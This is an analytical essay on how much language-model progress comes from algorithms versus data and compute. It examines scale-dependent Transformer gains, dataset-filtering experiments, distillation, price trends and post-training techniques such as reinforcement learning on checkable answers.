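If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. With 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, the exponent is 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. If we instead start from the Transformer's compute and calculate how much an LSTM would need to match its performance, the gain grows as C^(b/a−1), or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues' totals use the second convention, since the large models that people built were Transformers.

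In the experiments, the modern Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold at a loss of 5.3 to roughly 25-fold at a loss of 4.4. By contrast, modern and retro Transformers have almost the same scaling exponent, as do Transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gains from these changes as constant. This is reasonable, although even the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would multiply the gain by about 1.7 over five tenfold increases in computing power.

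The conclusion depends on whether the LSTMs were well tuned. If poor settings hurt larger LSTMs more, the LSTM line would be too flat, and the Transformer's advantage would seem to grow because of the settings rather than the design. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each design and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. They also found that dropout, the usual practice of randomly switching off parts of an LSTM during training, did harm here. Removing it lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times as much compute, a factor as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the Transformer at a loss of 5.3.

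Other settings may also put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Most come from a 2017 recipe for much smaller datasets. During training, the error signal in the LSTM reached back over only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from its full window of 128. The researchers also left out LSTM variants invented after 2018. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and concede that better settings could narrow the gap or even change its slope. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse for training Transformers, until a later study nearly closed that gap with the right settings.

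### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues identify the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to "Chinchilla scaling" as another change whose value depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute (C) on a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training text only as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow about equally, and developers switched to this approach. At 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, whereas Chinchilla scaling at 20 tokens per parameter gives about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. Later work traced the error in Kaplan's rule to the small size of the models tested, parameters omitted from the count and a detail of the learning-rate schedule.

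Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction rather than measuring it in training runs. They put both rules into the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published and compared how much compute each rule needs to reach the same loss. The gain is small for the runs that Kaplan studied, about 3.4-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and about 7-fold at 10^23 FLOP. But they used constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found to fit the data badly. With the refitted constants, a 3.7-fold gain would become about 2.3-fold.

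To get a total for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues took the compute of notable models from a trend line that rises 4.2-fold a year. The printed formulas return their results at a budget of about 10^22 FLOP, some fifty times less than Chinchilla's own training run. At that budget, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan scaling is worth a factor of 352, and the switch to Chinchilla scaling another 3.7. The remaining changes bring about 2.6, most of it an assumed factor of two for mixtures of experts. The product is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale:

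(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = 0.88

The factor of 352 depends on the factor of 3.7. The Transformers in the experiments already had a good balance of parameters and text, so the researchers had to divide the measured advantage over LSTMs by the gain from rebalancing. If that gain is 2.3 instead of 3.7, the 352 rises to about 570 and the total gain stays the same.

The total differs between versions of the paper. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930, about twice the current figure. The 22,000-fold estimate is about three times the ICML total and about 6.5 times the current one.

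A revision by a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty of the extrapolation. The largest experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate assumes that the lines stay straight for another five orders of magnitude. The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they measure only how well the points fit a line. They don't account for the possibility that the line bends at larger scales or that the settings were poor. When the researchers changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the formula's coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is too harsh, since it also changes losses that the experiments measured.

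In all of these variants, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. This is only limited reassurance, because the calculation holds every other gain constant at all scales. But even a gain of 485 is well above the limit of 100 for small runs. The gain at 2023 budgets would be as low as in small runs only if the slopes differed much less than they did in the experiments.

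### Other tests of scale dependence

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of the Transformer in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, using a different method. They call an innovation compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large runs, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every size. They classify the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20 to 50.

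The estimate comes from translation results in the paper that introduced the Transformer. A basic Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as another model trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, 23 times as much compute. A larger Transformer matched an ensemble of several models that took 52 times as much compute, but that figure includes the training of every model in the ensemble.

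These training runs used more compute than the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues but less than the budgets of 2023, so they offer a rough check on the extrapolation. For a retro Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, the fitted lines predict roughly a hundredfold advantage over LSTMs, several times the 23-fold advantage in the translation results. The task was different and the rivals were not all plain LSTMs, so the comparison can't refute the extrapolation. But it suggests that the Transformer had a smaller advantage over the best alternatives of its time than over the LSTM in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues.

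The two studies disagree more clearly about mixtures of experts. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 7 to 11, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a factor of two. The 11 comes from comparing the training hours of DeepSeek-V3 with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but these models differ in many other ways. The 7 is a training speed-up reported for the Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts. Sanderson and colleagues also cite a DeepSeek model that matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of only 2.5. A gain of two or three therefore seems a better guess for the period. It may be larger in later models, because researchers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts. Gundlach and colleagues note that these methods may depend on scale.

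Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on graphics processors) together gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model but only 1.80 in the larger one. The researchers count this as support for their classification because the changes helped at both sizes. But by their definition, a compute-independent innovation should help about equally at both sizes, and these gains differ by almost a factor of two.

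Two attention variants classified in the study as compute-dependent had gains of 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model, which means they wasted compute. The reported gains in the larger model were 0.93 and 0.96, but these don't match the losses printed beside them. Both variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain above 1 under the study's definition. Every run also stopped after 50,000 training steps, while full training takes about 600,000. With two model sizes and such short runs, the experiments provide little evidence about trends with scale.

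### How the rate depends on the reference model

When gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, with each trained on more than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because compute budgets grow 4.2-fold a year and the LSTM falls further behind in every larger run. (The exponents in the current version of the paper would give closer to 75%.) Their efficiency relative to dense Transformers stays at twice the dense models' level, so its growth rate is 0%.

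Both rates are correct. The first measures how much more compute people would have needed if nobody had invented the Transformer, and the second measures how much new ideas have improved the design already in use. A forecaster who wants to know how fast models would improve on a fixed budget needs the second rate, and a high first rate is not evidence that the second is high.

It is less clear how much this affects the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues used models of many sizes from the same years, and nearly all the models after 2018 were Transformers. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a regression like theirs should in principle find no progress, unless the close correlation between compute and date distorted the result. Gundlach and colleagues show that scale dependence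 could produce most of the estimate, but they don't rerun the regression to show that it did.

### What this implies for progress since 2018

Steven Byrnes, who wrote that essay in February 2026 and also wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, draws a strong conclusion from the experiments. He thinks the Transformer with well-chosen settings was one very important idea, and that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together brought perhaps another factor of ten, or about 30% a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, those other improvements account for about 16% of the growth in effective compute.

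Byrnes reaches ten by combining a factor of two or three for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of two for everything they left out. He doesn't include better data, post-training, methods for handling long passages or better use of particular chips, and he thinks several of these are very important. His figure therefore covers much less than the rates of software progress that other researchers report.

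Byrnes's factor of 10 is also a guess, and he says he has "no LLM training experience whatsoever". The first version of his essay put the factor at 3 to 5, and he raised it after readers commented. One commenter, who said an AI model had written most of the comment, listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments had not covered, and estimated that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, was worth about a factor of two. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the experiments cover innovations only up to the first half of 2023 and that several later ones are probably important. The slow rate that Byrnes infers for recent years therefore depends mostly on his own allowance for work that nobody in this debate has measured.

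The large gains may have depended on scale because good ideas need large amounts of compute, in which case methods would improve slowly if budgets stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, accepts that past progress favored large runs, but suggests that developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small budget, and a developer short of compute could not have tested methods for large budgets. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might turn to small runs and find gains that nobody has looked for.

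A footnote in the same paper gives this conjecture some support. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, now a very small model, by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The ablations imply a limit of 1.5-fold a year for small runs before 2023. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since training time also falls when programmers make better use of chips, and GPT-2 is much larger than any model in the ablations. GPT-2 has also become a popular target, with a public contest since 2024 to train its smallest version as fast as possible. If the direction of research matters, we would expect rapid progress where people compete on small models.

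Gundlach and colleagues trained every design on text from the same web collection, so their experiments can't measure progress from better training data. Such progress may account for some of the missing factor of 6.5. To measure it, researchers have to train the same design on different text.

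## Experiments that change the training data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues this from experience and proposes a test in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time, and he expects the newer data to help more than the newer design. In the experiment closest to this, better data made small training runs 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better designs and training recipes made them 3.7 times more efficient. It is much less clear that the largest models gained in the same proportion.

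### How better data saves compute

A model of a given size uses the same compute on every token, whether it learns anything from it or not. Most pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of it is spam, duplicates or leftover fragments from badly converted pages. Filtering removes these, so more of the compute goes to useful text. Mixing means choosing the proportions of web pages, books, computer code and other sources, so that a model meant for programming, say, doesn't have to train on a lot of celebrity news to see enough code.

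Developers can also add text that isn't on the web. They pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write questions with worked answers, which include reasoning that published text often omits. They can also use synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. It can give a model many examples of something rare, such as thousands of variations on a maths problem. Distillation also uses the output of an existing model.

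Controlled experiments have mostly tested filtering and mixing. Developers publish few details of their training sets, so far less public evidence exists about expert-written and synthetic data.

### Why loss cannot rank datasets

Loss is a good way to compare two model designs trained on the same text. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.95 is a perplexity of about 7. But perplexity depends on the text, as Gundlach and colleagues note, so it is nearly useless for comparing datasets. If researchers test each model on text held back from its own dataset, the scores aren't comparable because the tests differ. A model trained on one sentence repeated forever would have a loss near zero, despite having learned almost nothing. If they test every model on the same text, the model whose training data most resembles that text has an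 unfair advantage.

Researchers therefore score the models on benchmarks and measure how much compute it takes to reach a given score with each dataset. This comes closer to measuring what people want from a model, but the result depends on which benchmarks are used.

### One recipe, many datasets

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed a training recipe for each of five compute budgets, from 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Anyone can try a method of selecting text from the collection, train the standard model on the selected text and compare its scores on 53 tests. The researchers ran 416 such experiments. Their main score averages 22 of the tests, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

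Models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four well-known older datasets, scored between 34.2 and 36.9. The best of the four datasets was RefinedWeb, whose makers had removed spam and duplicates with fairly simple rules. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise good pages and kept only the top tenth, which raised the score to 41.0.

The results depended heavily on which examples of good pages the classifier was trained on. The successful classifier was trained on instructions written for AI assistants and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Filtering with a classifier trained on Wikipedia gave a score of only 35.7, slightly below that of RefinedWeb without any such filter. Human judgements of quality were also a poor guide. In smaller runs, adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers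 raised the score of an older dataset, C4, by 2.2 points but lowered that of the newly filtered dataset by 1.2.

Li and colleagues' best-known claims about compute come from comparisons with Meta's models. Their 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 280 billion tokens and Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion, so their model used about a seventh of the compute. It scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 45.8% for Llama 2. On the main score the two were nearly level, with 48.9 for their model and 49.2 for Llama 2, but Llama 2 led on the average of all 53 tests, 34.1 to 31.8. A longer training run came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. Meta's models also differ in recipe, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the data.

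In their survey of the literature, Gundlach and colleagues describe this as a tenfold gain, and put most older web datasets within a factor of three of one another. Tenfold is more than Li and colleagues claim in their headline results. A cleaner comparison in Li and colleagues' study shows a gain of about twofold. The same model needed 280 billion tokens to reach 37.3% on MMLU when trained on FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset, but only 140 billion to reach 38.3% when trained on their own dataset. That is still a larger gain than most changes in architecture have produced when tested one at a time.

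Leaked test questions do not explain the new dataset's results. When Li and colleagues deleted passages that matched questions from MMLU and trained again, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. But a filter that favours clear explanations and answers to questions gives the model a subtler advantage that this check can't detect, because it selects text that resembles the tests, most of which consist of questions. The model was weaker at code and maths, which Li and colleagues put down to their focus on language understanding.

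### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and his co-author Han varied both the data and the design. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and include changes to the architecture, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

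They trained models with five budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each pairing of recipe and dataset at a given budget, they tried several model sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same dataset to find the best size. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. At one budget, 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, they trained all 49 pairings.

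At 10^19 FLOP, the separate compute-equivalent gains were 12.0 for datasets and 3.7 for recipes.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Yearly gain | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better datasets | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Better model recipes | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both at once | 1.57 | about 15 |

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two separate gains.

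In the last row of the table, the two changes together bring a measured factor of about 15, although multiplying their separate gains would give 44. Suppose that both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline. If we count better data first, it brings 12.0 and leaves only 1.25 for the new recipes, so data gets 92% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If we count the recipes first, they bring 3.7 and data adds about 4, which gives data 52%. Averaging the two orders, as Ho and colleagues did for compute and algorithms, gives data 72%. Data comes out ahead in either order, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which change we count first.

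Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 pairings. This result covers scores at only one budget. It doesn't imply that savings in compute multiply, and their own combined figure suggests that they don't. They trained each pairing only once, so some of the remaining 12% is probably noise.

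Other results also suggest noise. The Pile, a later and more varied dataset, did much worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because patents and medical papers are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. GPT-NeoX, a later recipe than GPT-2, did worse at the largest budget, although its loss on one common dataset was lower. The settings also somewhat favored the newest recipe, OLMo-2, because it came with published learning rates for models of this size, while Patel and Han had to find rates for the other recipes through a limited search. If that search chose poor learning rates for the older recipes, the true gain from recipes is even smaller than 3.7.

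A reader commenting on the article objected to the benchmarks and called for generative perplexity, which measures how predictable one model's text is to a second model. This would avoid multiple-choice tests, but it would favor models whose writing resembles the second model's training data.

The bigger worry is scale, since Gopher, from 2021, used about 50,000 times more compute than the largest of these runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text, and that a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a developer who needs tens of trillions of tokens would have to repeat the same text dozens of times. Patel and Han add that new designs may be valuable mainly because they make huge training runs possible. An innovation that prevents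 breakdowns in large runs may show no gain in runs too small to have them.

Other considerations point the opposite way. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on under 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. In a run a hundred times larger, a developer limited to OpenWebText would have to repeat it several times, and the advantage of newer and larger datasets would grow. Filters and other ways of choosing data that work well for small models also tend to work well for larger ones, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing data, the scores in models with 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with the scores in models with 6.9 billion, although this doesn't show that the saving in compute stays as large.

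The 12-fold gain may not account for the missing factor of 6.5 between the ablation experiments and the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues measured loss on old collections of text, most of it from Wikipedia, and a filter that selects helpful explanations may do very little to reduce that loss. Gundlach and colleagues allow at most a factor of three for data and consider even that highly uncertain, though they cite Patel and Han for the possibility that newer datasets have a larger effect.

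In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses at a gain similar to Patel and Han's. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2 on the main score from *DataComp-LM* but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes splits this roughly 600-fold drop in cost into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of chips and 8 for better data. He chose the numbers to show that his view could fit the total, so they are only a plausible breakdown.

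### Data aimed at the tests

Patel and Han tested public web text, most of it selected from the same crawls. Millidge's argument covers a wider range of data. He compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, a much stronger model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical and attributes nearly all of the difference in performance to data. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included a vast amount of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions.

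He compares the effect to that of preparing a child for one exam from birth. That child will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen such an exam. He also supposes that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. If he is right, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from a change in what models learn, and different tests would show a smaller gain. The gain is still real, since mathematics and programming are skills people pay for, and practising them deliberately is a good way to acquire them. But a tenfold saving on a maths benchmark may not be tenfold on a task that nobody has written training data for.

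Millidge also cites spending on expert-written data as evidence. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers. Developers evidently think the data is worth buying, but we can't tell from their spending how much compute it saves. Millidge calls his case "theoretically just vibes", and the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 has an obvious weakness, since Qwen3 was also trained on a larger dataset.

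An older comparison shows how hard it is to separate the effects of methods and data in finished models. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while using roughly a tenth of their compute. The commenter saw this as evidence that DeepMind had better private methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had 20 times more text from books. Either explanation could be right, and finding out would require a training run that changes only the methods or only the data.

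Data and algorithms are hard to separate. Another commenter argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, which generated all its own training games. Patel does the opposite in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, treating reinforcement learning as a way of making data. The model attempts a task many times, a checking program picks out the successes, and the model learns to imitate them. By his definition, data explains a great deal of recent progress, but much of that data took compute to produce. Because the same method can be classified as either data or algorithms, the classification can't show how much researchers could still gain by inventing better learning methods.

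### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Anson Ho considers Millidge's argument for the importance of data the best he knows of, and thinks it is strongest on synthetic data and distillation. Distillation shows how a reported saving in training compute can depend mostly on which compute is counted.

A distilled model, the student, can learn from all the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns, and not only from the token that actually came next. If t is the teacher's probability for each possible token and s the student's, the student's training lowers

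loss = −Σ t · ln(s)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the example of a sentence that ends "the beginning of a beautiful" followed by a blank. Their teacher put high probabilities on "day" and "life" and small ones on "future", "story" and "world". A single example therefore teaches the student about many sensible endings, where the original text would have shown it only one.

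Their teacher was BERT, an influential language model with 110 million parameters. The student had 66 million and scored 77.0 on a collection of language tests, 97% of BERT's score of 79.5. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho quotes his earlier article, which says the student needed only 3% of BERT's training compute, a thirty- to forty-fold reduction.

The 3% figure seems to be a mix-up. Sanh and colleagues trained the student for about 90 hours on eight graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours. That is 2.9% of the 24,576 processor-hours used to train RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, which took 1,024 processors for a day. They give no such figure for BERT itself, so their paper doesn't show how much less computing the student needed than its teacher.

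Even a correct percentage would leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose training a teacher takes 100 units of compute and training a student takes 3. If we count only the student, compute falls by a factor of 33. But anyone who starts from nothing needs 103 units, slightly more than before, and gets the weaker model. The saving is real for someone who already has the teacher, and it grows with reuse. With ten students, each one's share of the total is 13 units. BERT's student had more than the teacher's predictions to build on, because Sanh and colleagues also started it with every second layer of the teacher. When they started it from random parameters instead, the score fell by 3.7 points.

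Epoch AI makes the same point about uncounted compute for synthetic data, which also often depends on a larger model. Studies of published models usually count only the compute for the final model, so they can show a large gain in efficiency each time a developer distils one. Ho also notes that distillation doesn't let a developer train a better model than the best existing one for the same budget. Distillation doesn't fully explain the fast rates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress.

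### Why falling prices are a different measure

The cost of using language models has fallen fast, and people sometimes cite this as evidence of better training methods. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the price per token, then used a regression to estimate how the cost of a given score changed over time. For the models that offered the best value, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

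Some of that fall in price comes from competition and some from cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open models. Anyone can download and run these models' parameters, so sellers have little room for large profit margins. The researchers then divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they call algorithmic progress. They note in a footnote that it may include better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts.

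The estimate based on price per answer is one of three that seem to agree in Byrnes's essay, but the other two concern training. Training a smaller model on extra text lowers the price per answer but makes training less efficient. Distillation has the same effect once we count the teacher model's compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* names distillation as the main cause of the threefold fall. A commenter objected that distillation should bring only one improvement, because once developers distil every small model, the gap between small and large models stays the same. Byrnes answered that a better teacher makes a better student of the same size, so each new teacher lets a smaller student reach the old score. His answer seems right, but it complicates using prices to measure progress in methods. If the new teacher is better because its developer spent ten times more on training,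 the small model still gets cheaper, and anyone relying on the price data would count pure scaling as algorithmic progress.

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger or reasoned for longer.

### What the short lag of open models can tell us

Patel also points to how quickly competitors catch up as evidence that data is the main driver of progress. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface, he reasons, but can't collect its training tricks that way. If the tricks were behind most of the progress, he argues, catching up should be harder than it is.

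However, distillation copies ability regardless of what produced it. Suppose a company invents a much better optimizer, and its model becomes better at maths as a result. A competitor who trains on the model's answers gets some of the benefit without learning about the optimizer. Competitors would therefore catch up quickly whether the original gain came from better methods or better data. The short lag is evidence that progress is easy to copy, but it provides very little evidence about what produced the original progress.

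Methods also spread through publications and through researchers who change employers, even if they take no documents with them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have published detailed descriptions of their models. According to a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, these cover ways of balancing experts, a compressed form of attention and a procedure for reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues, according to Epoch AI, that distillation is not the only reason Chinese models keep up with American ones.

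Better evidence would come from comparing developers that had one kind of access without the other. Patel's view would be favored if a developer with a closed model's answers but old methods kept pace, while another with the latest published methods but no such answers fell behind. Even that result would explain more about how followers catch up than about how leaders get ahead.

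## Comparisons of individual models and the gains from post-training

Comparing an old model with a new one that performs equally well measures how much cheaper an ability has become. Explaining the fall in cost is harder, because the two models usually differ in chips, data, training recipe and compute per answer. People also tend to publish the most striking comparisons, so the figures may not be typical. But these comparisons are the best public evidence about post-training, which the statistical studies capture poorly.

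### GPT-2 for less than $100

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, this cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), an open-source program for training small language models, has a public leaderboard for the training time needed to beat GPT-2 on the main score from *DataComp-LM*. In January 2026, Karpathy did it in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73.

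The 600-fold fall in cost equals a 2.5-fold fall each year. Chip-hours fell by a factor of 221, and the price per chip-hour fell by a factor of 2.7. These figures come from recorded times and rental prices but don't show how much of the saving came from faster chips and how much from better training.

Byrnes's breakdown has four factors: 6 for hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of chips and 8 for data. A measured trend supports only the hardware factor; the other three are guesses. According to Epoch AI, the number of operations a dollar buys rises by about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 6.3 over seven years. But this is a general trend, not a comparison of the two chips.

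Patel and Han's experiments offer a rough check on Byrnes's estimates, since their largest runs used about a quarter of the 4 × 10^19 FLOP that *nanochat* needs. Their separate gains for data and recipes, 12 and 3.7, are not far from Byrnes's 8 and 5, but their combined gain was only about 15, while Byrnes multiplies his to get 40. If 15 is right and hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of chips would have to account for nearly 7, not 2.5. The tests were different, so this doesn't refute his numbers, but it shows how easily the estimated contribution of each factor can change.

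The *nanochat* leaderboard also gives one fairly direct measurement of the effect of data. In March 2026, contributors switched to a newer dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, and the training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of 1.37. This brought the cost down to about $48, some 900 times less than GPT-2's. The newer model also finished slightly closer to the target score, which may explain a little of the time saved. Both datasets are modern, so the result can't confirm Byrnes's factor of 8 for the whole period since 2019.

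*nanochat*'s contributors repeatedly adjust the program to reach one score quickly, while GPT-2's developers did not know of that score. The saving on other abilities could be much smaller, particularly on kinds of text that the newer datasets leave out.

### GPT-3's training compute, five years later

The next comparison avoids the problem of chip prices by holding the number of operations fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match it. The estimate implies that improvements in methods and data were equivalent to multiplying compute by two to five each year, or by 32 to about 3,100 over five years.

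The range is wide partly because MMLU doesn't distinguish well between models with high scores. When scores approach the maximum, a few more correct answers can correspond to a huge increase in compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU when explaining why generations of GPT are hard to compare.

The comparison also leaves out some of the compute behind the newer model. gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers, while the GPT models used to draw the curve do not, so some of its advantage comes from compute used at inference. If OpenAI used larger models to write part of its training text, the comparison omits their compute too. The estimate is consistent with the threefold yearly gain found across published models, but one well-chosen pair is weak evidence of the usual rate.

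### Cheap improvements to finished models

Before reasoning models existed, developers had found many ways to improve a model after pre-training. Davidson and colleagues surveyed these methods in 2023, without running experiments of their own, and converted the gains into training compute. They usually looked for a published case in which a small improved model beat a larger ordinary one, and took the difference in training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train.

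| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain on favourable tests | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Organising copies of a model as an agent | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
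| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the post-training techniques improved results on the chosen benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved them more than a 20-fold increase would have. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

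The InstructGPT figure shows how misleading this conversion can be. It measures how well a model follows instructions, which an ordinary pre-trained model does badly because it has learned to continue text. More pre-training is a very inefficient way to fix this, so the gain looks enormous. On many other language tests, InstructGPT showed no gain. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and didn't know how large the total gain from combining the techniques would be. Multiplying the table's figures would be a mistake, since several of the techniques improve the same answers.

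### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The largest recent gains in post-training have come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical version of the procedure. The model receives a maths problem and writes 16 separate solutions, each with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward, r. The training program then calculates the advantage of each solution:

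advantage = r − average r of the 16 solutions

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The optimizer makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely. The updated model then tries the next batch of problems.

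Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. However, if all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

Reinforcement learning (RL) may not teach language models entirely new ways of reasoning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's solutions before and after RL training on maths. The average number of different strategies the model used per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have found it.

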